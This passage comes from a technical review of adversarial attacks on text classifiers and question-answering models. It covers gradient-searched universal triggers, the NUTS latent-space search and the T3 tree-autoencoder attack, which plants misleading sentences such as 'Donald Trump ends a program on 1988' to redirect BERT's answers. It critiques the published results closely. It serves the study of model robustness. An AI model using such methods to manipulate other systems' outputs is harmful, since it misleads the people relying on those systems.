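Wallace and colleagues search only over real tokens. For each position in the trigger, they use the gradient to estimate how much every word in the vocabulary would lower the loss, then try the most promising ones. The trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy from 86.2% to 29.1% on positive film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). The researchers barred words that express sentiment, since adding "amazing" to a bad review would prove little.

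They set no such limit on SNLI, where putting "nobody" before the hypothesis made one classifier label 99.4% of entailments as contradictions. But "nobody" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so many of those labels may be right. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) reports the same problem for a model that checks claims against evidence. Eight of the 18 best triggers were negation words such as "nothing" and "neither", which flip the claim's meaning. Adding a term for similarity to the original claim helped preserve the meaning but weakened the attack.

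Wallace and colleagues also found that their SNLI triggers were words that occurred unusually often with the target label in the dataset. "Nobody" ranked highest. The classifiers had apparently learned these associations as shortcuts.

### Following gradients to a fluent trigger

"Zoning tapping fiennes" is easy to spot. Song and colleagues look for triggers that read more like English, with a method they call Natural Universal Trigger Search (NUTS). It uses an ARAE model trained on a large collection of general text:

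1. Draw a random noise vector n₀, and let the generator and decoder turn it into a phrase.
2. Put the phrase in front of a batch of texts that share a correct label, and compute the classifier's loss for that label.
3. Move the noise vector in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If the vector is now more than 10 away from n₀, pull it straight back to a distance of 10.
5. Decode the new vector and repeat from step 2, for 1,000 steps in all.

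To get a gradient through the decoder, the attacker uses a relaxation similar to Gumbel-softmax. The decoder still outputs real words, but the gradient calculation treats each choice of word as smooth.

Song and colleagues cite Carlini and Wagner for the distance limit, although Carlini and Wagner penalise distance and set no maximum. The limit also has a different purpose here, which is to keep the noise in a region where the generator writes acceptable text. It does not preserve an original meaning, because the vector n₀ is random and does not encode any sentence. The limit is probably loose, because two random vectors are typically only about 14 apart if the noise has 100 numbers, as in Zhao, Dua and Singh's model. An advantage of starting from random noise is that the attack needs no inverter and so cannot suffer from reconstruction errors.

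They run the search from 256 starting points and rank the resulting triggers by

accuracy + 0.05 × GPT-2 loss

where accuracy is the classifier's accuracy with the trigger, and the GPT-2 loss measures how poorly that language model predicts each token of it. The lowest score wins. One extra unit of GPT-2 loss counts as much as five percentage points of accuracy.

This last step accounts for much of the fluency. Without it, the SST triggers were less than one percentage point stronger, but their GPT-2 loss was about two units higher, which makes each token seven to nine times less probable. Giving Wallace and colleagues' method 256 starting points and the same ranking did not make its triggers more natural, so the generator also matters.

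### How well the natural triggers work

Song and colleagues attacked an LSTM on SST and a stronger network on SNLI. They also tried two simple alternatives without gradients, taking either the best of 256 random phrases from the generator or the best of 256 random strings of words. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy with eight-word triggers.

| Trigger | SST positive | SST negative | SNLI entailment | SNLI neutral | SNLI contradiction |
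|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 82.6% | 89.8% | 86.5% | 79.8% |
| Wallace and colleagues' method | 15.5% | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 23.0% |
| NUTS | 27.0% | 8.6% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 26.8% |
| Best random phrase from the generator | 43.2% | 39.7% | 0.0% | 8.0% | 42.8% |
| Best random string of words | 41.6% | 20.1% | 0.0% | 7.8% | 50.8% |

We can learn almost nothing about the classifier from the entailment results, spectacular as they look. NUTS prepends the trigger "some black women taking the photo last month" to the hypothesis. A caption about men playing football does not entail a hypothesis that begins this way, so the classifier is right to change its answer. A random phrase has the same effect. The neutral results have a similar flaw, since "the man drowned in hospital and died in" contradicts most captions.

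Contradictions are a fairer test because extra words rarely make a false caption true. On these, using gradients lowered accuracy to 26.8%, compared with 42.8% for random phrases. The advantage was even larger on negative film reviews.

The SST triggers are also the most convincing adversarial examples. The trigger for positive reviews was "the accident forced the empty windows shut down", and the one for negative reviews was "will deliver a deeply affected children from parents". Few readers would interpret a reviewer's opinion differently with either phrase in front of the review, although the phrase might seem out of place.

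Crowdworkers found the triggers from NUTS, Song and colleagues' method, more natural than Wallace and colleagues', but they judged NUTS texts less natural than unaltered text. When workers compared the triggers alone, 78% of answers favoured NUTS and 11% favoured the older method. With the original text attached, the figures were 61% and 22%. When workers judged single texts, they called 44% of the NUTS texts natural, compared with 23% for the older method and 83% for unaltered text.

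The evidence from grammar checkers is much weaker. One checker reported errors in 12.5% of the words in the NUTS triggers for SST and 15.6% for the older triggers. Each method's six SST triggers contained 32 words in total, so these rates amount to four errors and five errors.

The triggers also transferred to other classifiers, though unevenly. Those built against the LSTM lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy by 14 percentage points on positive reviews and 51 on negative ones.

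Other researchers have since made triggers fluent without a latent space. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) keeps Wallace and colleagues' token search but accepts only common patterns of parts of speech and penalises phrases to which GPT-2 assigns low probability. The resulting triggers cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to as low as 4%. One trigger, "irredeemably disgusting garbage", is fluent because it is an ordinary insult, but a review that opens with it may well deserve a negative label.

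Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, had one language model propose additions to maths problems and tested them on another. They then tried three of these sentences on DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons step by step. Its error rate was normally 1.5%, and at least one of the three sentences led to a wrong answer on 4.5% of problems. The best known, a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, seems to have done little by itself. According to the abstract, it more than doubles the chance of an error, but the detailed results give a factor of 1.0 for DeepSeek R1 and 1.24 for a smaller model.

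### What remains of the Carlini–Wagner objective

Both latent-space attacks keep part of Carlini and Wagner's objective, but neither uses the margin loss:

| Attack | Role of distance | What drives the search | Can it be targeted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | Minimised, as one term of a sum | Margin loss | Yes |
| Zhao, Dua and Singh | Minimised, from the original sentence's vector | A yes-or-no check of the output | Yes, with a different check |
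| NUTS | Limited, from a random vector | Cross-entropy of the correct label | Yes, with a different loss |

The published classifier attacks are untargeted. This matters only on SNLI, because SST has only two classes. Zhao, Dua and Singh could target class t by requiring f(G(z)) = t, but fewer random vectors would pass, so the search would need more queries. Song and colleagues could, like Wallace and colleagues, lower the loss for the target label instead of raising it for the correct one.

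The lack of a margin loss probably hurts NUTS more than it would hurt an attack on a single text. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the correct label's logit is one minus that label's probability. A review whose correct label has a probability of 0.99 therefore contributes a slope of 0.01, while a review that the classifier already gets wrong, with a probability of 0.01 for the correct label, contributes 0.99. As a result, the reviews that the trigger has already flipped have the most influence on the search. A margin loss with κ = 0 would ignore those reviews and give full weight to the rest.

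## How does T3 run the Carlini–Wagner attack through a tree autoencoder?

T3 brings the margin loss back into a latent-space attack. Wang and colleagues released it in 2019 as AdvCodec and published it as T3 in 2020. The attack encodes a sentence as a vector and moves the vector by gradient descent on almost the same objective that Carlini and Wagner used for images. It then decodes the vector and adds the resulting sentence to an otherwise unchanged text. Its autoencoder follows the sentence's grammatical structure instead of reading the words from left to right.

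### A sentence as a tree

A dependency tree links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on, called its head, and names the relation between the two. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the example "United canceled the flight", which has this tree:

| Word | Head | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| canceled | none | root |
| United | canceled | subject |
| flight | canceled | object |
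| the | flight | determiner |

In a dependency tree, every word except the root has a head, and exactly one path leads from the root to each word. Wang and colleagues get their trees from Stanford's CoreNLP parser. If it parses a sentence incorrectly, the encoder and decoder both use the wrong tree.

### Encoding from the words up

The encoder is a Tree-LSTM, a network that Tai, Socher and Manning (2015), in *Improved Semantic Representations From Tree-Structured Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, designed for this kind of structure. An ordinary LSTM combines each word with a summary of the words before it. A Tree-LSTM combines each word with summaries of the words that depend on it, its children. For word j with children k, the main steps are

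h̃ⱼ = Σₖ hₖ
cⱼ = iⱼ ⊙ uⱼ + Σₖ fⱼₖ ⊙ cₖ
hⱼ = oⱼ ⊙ tanh(cⱼ)

Here hⱼ is the vector that the word passes up to its head, cⱼ is its internal memory, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. The new content uⱼ depends on the word's own embedding and on h̃ⱼ, the sum of the children's vectors. The gates i, f and o hold numbers between 0 and 1 that set, respectively, how much new content to add, how much of each child's memory to keep and how much of the result to pass on.

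In the example, the encoder processes "the" before "flight", and both "flight" and "United" before "canceled". T3's diagrams place one more node, labelled ROOT, above the verb. ROOT's vector of 300 numbers represents the whole sentence.

The equations above sum the children's vectors, so they ignore the children's order. In a dependency tree, "cats" and "trees" are both children of "climb", so "cats climb trees" and "trees climb cats" get the same vector, even though Tai and colleagues use this pair to show why a network needs more than a bag of words. Wang and colleagues attach to each child's vector a second vector that represents the child's relation to its head. The sum still doesn't record which relation belonged to which child, but the network computes the gate fⱼₖ from one child at a time, so the gate can take different values for "cats" as a subject and "cats" as an object.

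### Decoding from the root down

Wang and colleagues found no existing decoder for such trees and built their own. It starts at ROOT and works down the same tree one level at a time, producing one word per node. For node j with head i,

hⱼ = LSTM([hᵢ; wᵢ; dᵢⱼ])
yⱼ = the word with the highest logit in W·hⱼ + b

The decoder takes as input the head's state hᵢ, the embedding wᵢ of the word just chosen for the head, and a vector dᵢⱼ for the relation between the head and its dependent. For "United canceled the flight", it chooses the verb first, then the subject and object, and then the determiner for "flight".

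The formula seems incomplete. One of the paper's diagrams shows a decoded sentence about a "sleepy brown" cat, in which both adjectives have the same head and relation. Read literally, the formula gives both adjectives identical inputs, so it would produce the same word twice. The program presumably also carries some memory from one node to the next.

The training loss is the usual one for a text autoencoder, except that the encoder E and the decoder both receive the tree s:

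L = −log p(x | s, E(x, s))

The vector therefore only has to encode the choice of words. After 30 passes through 500,000 Yelp reviews, the tree autoencoder's loss on unseen text was 0.63, compared with 1.43 for a left-to-right LSTM autoencoder. If these are averages per word, the typical probability of the correct word was 53% for the tree model and 24% for the LSTM. The comparison favours the tree model because its decoder is given the number of words and the relations between them in advance. Wang and colleagues used the same autoencoder for Wikipedia passages, which are quite unlike restaurant reviews.

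The loss contains no KL penalty, critic or noise. Nothing in it trains the encoder to place similar sentences close together, so Shen and colleagues' argument about arbitrary layouts applies here too. The title page of Wang and colleagues' paper describes the attack as "Tree-Autoencoder Regularized", while the conference listing uses "Constrained". "Constrained" is more accurate, because the constraint comes from the tree and not from the latent space.

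### What the fixed tree preserves and forbids

During the attack, the decoder receives a changed vector but the original tree. The new sentence therefore has the same number of tokens as the original, in the same order, each with the same assigned relation to its head. The attack can't turn an active sentence into a passive one, add a clause or drop an adjective. It also can't insert a "not" where the tree has no place for one, although it can replace an existing "not", as it did in the review with "thieves very big".

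The tree doesn't guarantee that new words fit their grammatical roles. In "an emergency situation", "emergency" is a noun that forms a compound with "situation". When the attack replaced it with "appalled", the decoder still treated the new word as part of a compound, although it isn't a noun. Parsing the new sentence would probably give a different tree. The decoder learned from real sentences which words usually occur in each relation, but a large enough change to the vector can still make it produce an unusual one.

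### The objective beside the image version

For an original text x and a target class t, Wang and colleagues look for the change z* to the latent vector z that solves

minimise ‖z*‖ + c · f(z + z*)

with

f(z′) = max( max{Z([G(z′, s); x])ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z([G(z′, s); x])ₜ , −κ )

G is the decoder, Z gives the classifier's logits, and [G(z′, s); x] is the decoded sentence joined to the original text. This is Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, computed on text that includes the decoder's output. The encoder produces z from a sentence called the seed. For a review, the seed can be any sentence in the review.

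| | Image attack (L2) | T3 |
|---|---|---|
| What the optimiser changes | one number w per pixel value | the seed's latent vector |
| What the distance compares | the altered image and the original image | the new latent vector and the seed's |
| What the classifier reads | the altered image | the new sentence plus the unaltered text |
| What keeps the input valid | tanh | the decoder |
| Final conversion | rounding to whole pixel values | choosing one word per node |
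| Gradient steps for each setting of the constants | up to 10,000 | 100 |

The distance term in T3 keeps the added sentence near its seed, whereas in the image attack it limits how far the picture moves from the original. The original text x doesn't appear in T3's distance term because the attack never changes it. Keeping the added sentence near its seed is a reasonable safeguard for a review, because if z* is zero and the decoder makes no mistakes, the attack only repeats something the reviewer already wrote.

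Carlini and Wagner square the distance, while the formula for T3 uses the plain norm. In the earlier toy problem, the margin started at 3 and fell by 2 for every unit of change. With a squared distance, the solution moved further as c increased. With the plain norm, each unit of change adds 1 to the distance term and takes 2c off the margin term. The best solution stays at zero if c is below 0.5 and moves to 1.5, where the attack succeeds, if c is above 0.5. Real networks aren't linear, but with the plain norm the solution still tends to jump as c increases instead of moving gradually.

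T3 does not need Carlini and Wagner's tanh change of variables, because the decoder accepts any vector and always outputs words. But the last step of the Tree-LSTM encoder multiplies a gate between 0 and 1 by a tanh between −1 and 1, so every number in z lies between −1 and 1. Adding z* can take the vector outside that range, and the decoder was not trained on such vectors. An attacker could have used the change of variables to keep the search within the range of possible encodings.

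This could plausibly happen with the settings that Wang and colleagues chose. They use Adam with a learning rate of 0.6. Adam rescales the gradient for each variable, so its first step changes every number by about the learning rate, however small the gradient is. For a sentence vector of 300 numbers, that step has a length of 0.6 × √300, or about 10.4, while the longest vector the encoder could produce has a length of about 17.3. Two such steps in the same direction would take every number that started near zero out of range.

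T3's search can manage with only 100 steps partly because the steps are large. Even for images, Carlini and Wagner found that Adam usually came within 5% of the best solution in the first 1,000 steps, and T3 has far fewer variables than an attack on a photograph. T3's published pseudocode also stops as soon as the decoded sentence achieves the goal, whereas the image attack keeps going to make the change smaller. T3 may therefore return a sentence that is further from the seed than necessary.

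Wang and colleagues choose both c and κ by binary search and credit this method to Carlini and Wagner, who searched only for c. As with images, a larger value of either constant tends to push the result further from its starting point. Wang and colleagues describe choosing κ as balancing the success rate against keeping the meaning. A larger κ is also useful in T3 because the final choice of words can eliminate a small lead.

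### Passing a gradient through a choice of words

The decoder's choice of a word at each node blocks the gradient that the attack needs to update z*. During the search, T3 therefore replaces the choice with a softmax:

yⱼ* = softmax((W·hⱼ + b) / τ)

This gives every word in the decoder's vocabulary a share between 0 and 1 that changes smoothly with the logits. As in defensive distillation, a high temperature τ makes the shares more even. T3 lowers τ during the search, so that one word gradually takes almost the whole share. At the end, it goes back to outputting only the top word at each node.

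The usual way to pass these shares to the classifier is to multiply them by the embedding table, which gives a weighted average of word embeddings. *Plug and Play with Prompts* (2024), which steers a language model with gradients from a classifier, does this explicitly. A slot that is 60% "good" and 40% "bad" becomes a point between the two embeddings, like the points that no text can produce in a direct attack on embeddings. This works only if the classifier has an embedding for each word in the decoder's vocabulary, or some way to match the two vocabularies.

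The technique is older than T3. *Style Transfer Through Back-Translation* (2018) uses the same formula to train a text generator with feedback from a classifier and lowers the temperature as training proceeds. T3 applies it to the search for a single sentence, with the weights of both networks fixed. (A related method, Gumbel-softmax, treats the word choice as a random draw and smooths the draw.)

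Suppose the decoder is filling in the last word of "The room was …" and has a vocabulary of only three words. The classifier gives "lively" a score of 1, "noisy" −2 and "filthy" −3. For simplicity, the score of a mixture is the weighted average of these three scores. The attacker wants the classifier to label the review negative, which it does if the score is below zero.

| | Decoder's logit | Share at τ = 1 | Share at τ = 0.1 | Hard choice |
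|---|---|---|---|---|
| "lively" | 2.0 | 50.6% | 99.3% | 100% |
| "noisy" | 1.5 | 30.7% | 0.7% | 0% |
| "filthy" | 1.0 | 18.6% | less than 0.1% | 0% |
| Classifier's score | | −0.67 | 0.98 | 1 |

At a temperature of 1, the attack seems to have succeeded, because the classifier's input is a blend that is half negative. The hard choice then puts "lively" in the sentence, which makes the label positive and moves the score from −0.67 to 1. This error is harder to repair than one from rounding pixels, because the decoder's second choice may be a very different word.

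At a temperature τ of 0.1, the blend is almost the same as the final sentence, so the search can detect that it hasn't succeeded yet. But starting at a very low temperature would make the gradient too weak. In the example, raising the logit of "noisy" lowers the score at a rate of 0.41 when τ is 1, 0.20 when τ is 0.1 and only 0.003 when τ is 0.05. Starting at a high temperature lets the search compare many words, and lowering it later makes the search settle on words that work without being blended.

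*Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) notes that this kind of approximation becomes accurate as the temperature approaches zero. It also describes a drawback for systems that train a generator against a network that tries to recognise generated text. The recognising network's task becomes much easier, because real sentences have exactly one word in each position and relaxed ones don't. An attacker has a similar problem, because a classifier trained only on real words can respond to a blend in ways that don't carry over to any of the words in it, and the search will exploit such responses if they lower the loss.

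The tree can widen the gap because each node receives the embedding of the word above it. If the relaxed decoder also passes blended embeddings down the tree, as *Plug and Play with Prompts* does from one word to the next, a node may receive an equal blend of the embeddings for "ended" and "stopped" during the search, but only the one for "stopped" at the end. This changes the node's logits, and may change its word and the words of its children.

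T3 has no equivalent of Carlini and Wagner's repair step. According to its flow chart, it gives the decoded text to the target model, checks whether the attack has achieved its goal, and resumes optimising if it hasn't. This check prevents T3 from reporting a success that exists only for a blend, but it doesn't help when the search has settled on a blend with no successful sentence nearby.

### One vector for the sentence, or one for each word

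Wang and colleagues run the attack in two versions. T3(Sent) changes only the ROOT vector, so the optimiser adjusts 300 numbers however long the sentence is. The change passes down through every node, so any word can change. T3(Word) joins all the word vectors into one long vector and changes that, so the optimiser adjusts 2,400 numbers for a seed of eight tokens. Wang and colleagues call these word vectors "leaf" embeddings, although many words in a dependency tree, including the main verb, aren't leaves.

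T3(Word) can change individual words more freely than T3(Sent). To replace one noun, T3(Sent) has to find a direction in the sentence space that changes the noun, and that direction may well change the verb and a preposition too. T3(Word) can move the noun's own vector without changing the other words' vectors, as it did with "emergency", but the words have less influence on one another.

The extra freedom brings back a problem from direct attacks on embeddings, because an L2 norm favours small changes to many words. T3(Word)'s objective has no term like Seq2Sick's group lasso to counter this. A word whose vector moves only slightly usually keeps the top logit and comes out of the hard choice unchanged, and whatever its small change contributed to the blend is then lost.

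The paper gives the decoder's equations only for a vector passed down from the root, so it's less clear how the tree guides the word-level version, T3(Word). On their code page, Wang and colleagues tell users to train the tree autoencoder before running T3(Sent) but don't mention T3(Word). In the paper, they suggest that T3(Sent) makes more use of the tree because the grammatical constraints act during decoding. The argument that a decoder keeps a sentence coherent therefore applies mainly to T3(Sent).

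### A loss for wrong answers

T3 also attacks models that answer a question by marking a passage in a paragraph. Such a model computes two logits for every token, one for the answer starting there and one for it ending there. Each set of logits works like a classifier whose classes are positions, so T3 adds two margin losses:

f(z′) = Σⱼ max( max{Zⱼ([x; G(z′, s)])ᵢ : i ≠ tⱼ} − Zⱼ([x; G(z′, s)])ₜⱼ , −κ )

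where j is 1 for the start and 2 for the end, and t₁ and t₂ are the positions that the attacker wants the model to choose.

Suppose the correct answer is "Jonathan Powell" and the attacker wants "Donald Trump". "Jonathan" has the highest start logit, 6.0, and "Donald" has 2.5, so the first margin is 3.5. If "Powell" has the highest end logit, 5.0, and "Trump" has 4.0, the second margin is 1.0 and the loss is 4.5. With κ = 0, the loss reaches zero only when "Donald" and "Trump" have logits at least as high as any other start and end positions. With a larger κ, the loss can be negative even if the attack fails. If κ is 1, a start margin of −1 and an end margin of 0.5 add up to −0.5, although the model's answer still doesn't end at "Trump". The attack therefore has to check the model's answer as well as the loss.

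The attacker can choose between two goals. A position-targeted attack tries to make the model select a chosen span of the added sentence, but the optimiser may change the words in that span. An answer-targeted attack tries to make the model return specific words chosen in advance. These words need protection, because the decoder could otherwise change a target such as "Donald Trump".

T3 protects the answer with two gates, which apply to the tokens in the target span:

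yⱼ ← g₁ ⊙ yⱼ + g₂ ⊙ xⱼ

Here yⱼ is the decoder's token and xⱼ is the seed's. An answer-targeted attack sets g₁ = 0 and g₂ = 1, which discards the decoder's output in the span and copies the seed's words. A position-targeted attack sets g₁ = 1 and g₂ = 0, which keeps the decoder's output. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack similarly freezes pixels, but it freezes those that matter least to the attack, while T3 freezes the tokens that matter most to the attacker.

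### From a question to a decoded sentence

The seed for a question has to contain a wrong answer in a plausible setting, so it can't be just any sentence from the paragraph. Wang and colleagues build it from the question, reasoning that a model matches text to the question and gives more weight to a sentence with the same words. They also tried random sentences and altered copies of the answer sentence, but these worked less well.

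Their main example uses a Wikipedia paragraph about a long-running BBC series and the question "Who ended the series in 1989?" The paragraph reports that production stopped that year and names Jonathan Powell, the controller of BBC 1, as the person who suspended it. With "Donald Trump" as the target answer, the attack runs as follows:

1. A program that labels who did what to whom splits the question into its verb, "ended", and the parts that belong to the verb. A set of rules removes the part with the question word, which leaves the equivalent of "someone ended the series in 1989".
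2. The attack finds the sentence that contains the model's original answer and works out which role the answer plays there. It puts the target answer into the gap, giving the seed "Donald Trump ended the series in 1989." (For a position-targeted attack, it would use words whose GloVe vectors are close to those of the original answer.)
3. The parser builds the seed's tree, with "ended" below ROOT, and the encoder turns the seed into a vector.
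4. The decoder turns the changed vector into a relaxed sentence with the same tree, while the gates hold "Donald Trump" in place.
5. The attack adds this sentence to the end of the paragraph, computes the loss from the start and end logits, and updates z* with Adam.
6. It repeats steps 4 and 5 until the decoded sentence produces the target answer and also passes a check against the paragraph, or until it runs out of steps and counts as a failure.

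The result is "Donald Trump ends a program on 1988", and the model's answer changes from "Jonathan Powell" to "Donald Trump".

The check in the last step is necessary because the seed contradicts the paragraph. If Powell ended the series in 1989, Donald Trump did not, and a reader who believed the added sentence could reasonably give the attacker's answer. Wang and colleagues therefore require that the added sentence share no words with the sentence containing the correct answer. The seed fails this test because it shares "the", "in" and "1989" with the sentence about Powell. In the final version, these words are replaced by "a", "on" and "1988". Changing the year does the most to remove the contradiction, because a program that ended in 1988 can't be the series in the question.

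"Ended" and "series" don't occur in the answer sentence, so the rule didn't require "ends" and "program". The words "ends" and "program" may have lowered the loss, or they may be side effects of changing one vector that controls the whole sentence.

In the image attack, a change of zero gives the original picture, so a small distance keeps the result harmless. Here, a change of zero gives a false statement about the question, so a small distance keeps the added sentence close to a contradiction. The distance term therefore conflicts with the rule. A good model might also return "Donald Trump" for the unaltered seed, in which case the optimiser would have to get past the rule while preserving that answer.

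Checking for shared words is a crude test for contradiction. For the question "Who served his dinner?", about the inventor Nikola Tesla, the attack produced "Donald Trump serves her supper". The answer sentence contains "his dinner", so the attack had to replace both words. "Supper" passes the test although it means almost the same as "dinner". Without the change from "his" to "her", the sentence would name a second person who served Tesla.

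Some of the published examples also break the rule as stated. "Donald Trump ends a program on 1988" shares the word "a" with the answer sentence, though exempting very common words might be sensible. But another added sentence, about a company whose advertisement ran free of charge, shares "free" with the sentence that gives the correct answer. The program must have applied a looser test than the paper describes.

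## How often does T3 succeed, and do its sentences leave the meaning intact?

Wang and colleagues tested T3 on models that predict the star rating of a Yelp review and models that answer questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Most of their results are for the word-level version, T3(Word). The sentence-level version, T3(Sent), produces text that reads better but is a weaker attack.

### Star ratings

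The researchers trained two classifiers, BERT and a self-attentive model (SAM), on 500,000 reviews. SAM is an LSTM that learns which parts of a text to weight most heavily. Both classifiers predicted the right number of stars for about 70% of reviews. The attack tried to change the predicted rating to five stars if a review had fewer than three, and to one star if it had more than three.

The T3 paper compares T3 with Seq2Sick and with TextFooler, which swaps words for synonyms until the label changes. All three attacks could edit only a sentence placed in front of the review. In the transfer tests, the attacker created the text using one classifier and then used it to attack the other.

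| | BERT: target rating | BERT: any wrong rating | SAM: target rating | SAM: any wrong rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T3(Word), full access | 99.0% | 99.3% | 95.6% | 96.7% |
| Seq2Sick, full access | 97.4% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 95.2% |
| T3(Word), transfer | 49.9% | 68.6% | 51.6% | 66.9% |
| Seq2Sick, transfer | 21.8% | 51.0% | 33.3% | 58.3% |
| TextFooler | 4.2% | 31.8% | 11.3% | 39.5% |

With full access, both gradient attacks almost always succeed, so the test doesn't show which is stronger. The gap on transfer is much larger, but the autoencoder may not be the reason. T3 searches for a good value of κ, the lead that the target class must reach. Wang and colleagues gave Seq2Sick a loss equal to the highest logit minus the target's, which drops to zero as soon as the target's logit is the highest. Minimising that loss therefore doesn't push the lead any higher, and Carlini and Wagner had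 found on handwritten digits that a larger lead makes transfer far more likely. Running Seq2Sick with the same search for κ would have shown how much the autoencoder adds.

BERT gives about 30% of reviews the wrong rating even without an attack. If the columns for any wrong rating include those reviews, TextFooler's 31.8% means that it had almost no effect.

In one striking success, the reviewer had compared a place to a Steinbeck novel, said they expected to see donkeys and chickens walking around, and ended by calling it awful. T3(Sent) added a copy of the sentence about the animals to the front of the review, changing "donkeys and chickens" to "chickens and chickens". Although no reader would take the added sentence as praise, the predicted rating went from the lowest to the highest.

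However, T3(Sent) succeeds less often than T3(Word). BERT still rated 36.3% of reviews correctly under T3(Sent), and SAM 19.0%, compared with 0.7% and 3.3% under T3(Word). The difference was larger when the researchers tried the texts on a second BERT classifier with different weights, where T3(Word) reached the target rating on 82.0% of reviews and T3(Sent) on 21.7%.

### Questions and answers

For question answering, Wang and colleagues used the same 1,000 questions as Jia and Liang, from a dataset called SQuAD. They attacked BERT and an older network called BiDAF, and compared T3 with Jia and Liang's main attack, AddSent, which builds its sentence largely by rule:

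1. It changes the question's meaning by replacing nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with near neighbours.
2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list.
3. About 50 rules combine the two into a statement. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
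4. Five crowdworkers each correct the grammar, and three others throw out versions that are still ungrammatical or that contradict the real answer.
5. The attack tries the remaining versions on the model and keeps the one that causes the worst answer.

The table shows exact match, the percentage of questions for which the model still gives exactly the right answer. A lower number means a stronger attack.

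| Attack | Access to the target model | BERT | BiDAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 81.2 | 60.0 |
| T3(Word), position-targeted | full | 29.3 | 15.0 |
| T3(Word), answer-targeted | full | 43.2 | 21.0 |
| T3(Sent) | full | 49.1 | 29.3 |
| T3(Word), position-targeted, built on another copy of the same network | none | 32.3 | 18.9 |
| T3(Word), position-targeted, built on the other network | none | 52.8 | 29.2 |
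| AddSent | up to five queries | 46.8 | 25.3 |

With full access to the model, T3(Word) does far more damage than AddSent, but T3(Sent) does slightly less, even though T3(Sent) can follow the model's gradients and AddSent can't. T3(Word) also does less damage than AddSent when its sentences are transferred from one kind of network to the other. Wang and colleagues claim that T3 beats AddSent only when the two networhave the same architecture, and the results support that claim. T3 does have the advantage that its transferred sentences need no queries to the target and no crowdworkers.

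T3 can make the model return a particular wrong answer, which AddSent was not designed to do. T3(Word) succeeded on 43.4% of questions with BERT and 71.2% with BiDAF, and T3(Sent) on 32.1% and 53.3%. Universal triggers succeeded on 1.4% and 21.2%, but the comparison is uneven because a trigger is one string used for every question, while T3 writes a new sentence for each.

After the attack, BERT still had a much higher F1 score than BiDAF, at 33.2 against 17.6. Wang and colleagues conclude that BERT is insecure because its score fell by 55.4 points, compared with 53.0 for BiDAF. But BERT started 18 points higher, so the larger drop doesn't seem to show that it is less robust.

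### How much of the work does the seed do?

In question answering, T3(Word)'s success depends heavily on the seed sentence. BERT's exact match fell to 29.3 when the seed was built from the question, as in "Donald Trump ended the series in 1989". It fell only to 50.6 when the seed was based on the sentence containing the real answer, and to 67.9 when the seed was a random sentence from the paragraph. All three attacks had the same number of steps, and the last two did worse than AddSent.

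Wang and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which is to add the question-based seed to the paragraph without optimising it, so we can't tell from their results how much of the damage the optimiser causes. A few other results give a rough idea.

The closest substitute for an unaltered T3 seed is AddOneSent, Jia and Liang's version of AddSent that adds one approved sentence at random without querying the model. It lowered the average F1 score of sixteen systems from 75 to 47. BiDAF's score fell by about 30 points, from 75.5 to 45.7. On Wang and colleagues' own BiDAF model, T3(Sent) lowered the score by 37 points and T3(Word) by 53. The two BiDAF models were trained separately, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that adding a related sentence causes much of the drop before any optimisation. An unaltered T3 seed might lower the score even more than AddOneSent because it stays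 closer to the question, but it wouldn't be a fair attack because it would contradict the paragraph.

The transfer results fit this reading. When the researchers took the T3(Sent) sentences built against one BERT model and tried them on another, exact match was 47.0, slightly lower than the 49.1 on the model under attack. If the sentences exploited quirks of the first model, they should have lost strength on the second. They more likely exploit a habit that both models share, such as trusting a sentence that repeats the question's words, and the seed repeats those words from the start. (The second model may also have been a little weaker to begin with, as its score without an attack isn't given.)

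The optimiser clearly has an effect, however. T3(Word) and T3(Sent) start from the same kind of seed, yet T3(Word) leaves BERT with 20 fewer right answers in every 100 than T3(Sent) does. Even from a random seed, it reduced BERT's right answers by 13 in every 100.

### Does the tree matter?

Wang and colleagues also replaced the tree autoencoder with an ordinary one that reads and writes from left to right. The attack then barely worked, lowering BiDAF's exact match only from 60.0 to 51.3. T3(Sent) lowered it to 29.3 and T3(Word) to 15.0.

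The two autoencoders differed in more than their structure, so this result is weaker evidence for the tree than it looks. The left-to-right autoencoder had more than twice the reconstruction loss, so it probably garbled many seeds and lost the question words that made them effective. The attack using it lowered BiDAF's F1 score by only 13 points, less than half the drop that AddOneSent caused without any optimisation, so the seeds were probably damaged before optimisation began.

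The left-to-right decoder also used attention, which gives it access to the encoder's vector for each word. If the attack changed only the sentence vector, the decoder could still have recovered the original words from these word vectors. The experiment therefore shows that T3 needs a good autoencoder, but a fair test of the tree would need a left-to-right model that reconstructs sentences as well as the tree model does.

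### What human readers made of the texts

Wang and colleagues tested whether the attacked texts mislead people by having 505 crowdworkers rate reviews and answer questions. They used 100 texts per task, in their original and attacked forms, and took the majority vote for each text.

| | Original | T3(Sent) | T3(Word) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment accuracy | 95% | 82% | 82% |
| Question answering, F1 | 91.0 | 81.8 | 82.9 |

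The T3 paper describes human performance as "barely affected", which understates the effect on sentiment. Workers made 18 mistakes in 100 reviews instead of 5, a difference too large to be due to chance alone. One reason may be that the attack on a favourable review often puts a negative word near the start. Someone reading "Food quality is consistent appalled well no matter when you come" could reasonably be unsure whether the review is favourable.

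Wang and colleagues argue that T3 misleads people less than AddSent, for which they cite a 14% drop in human performance. That figure comes from AddSent's worst-of-five test, which exaggerates the effect on people. AddOneSent shows people one attacked text per question, as T3 does, and it lowered their scores by only 3.4 points. T3 lowered them by more than twice as much.

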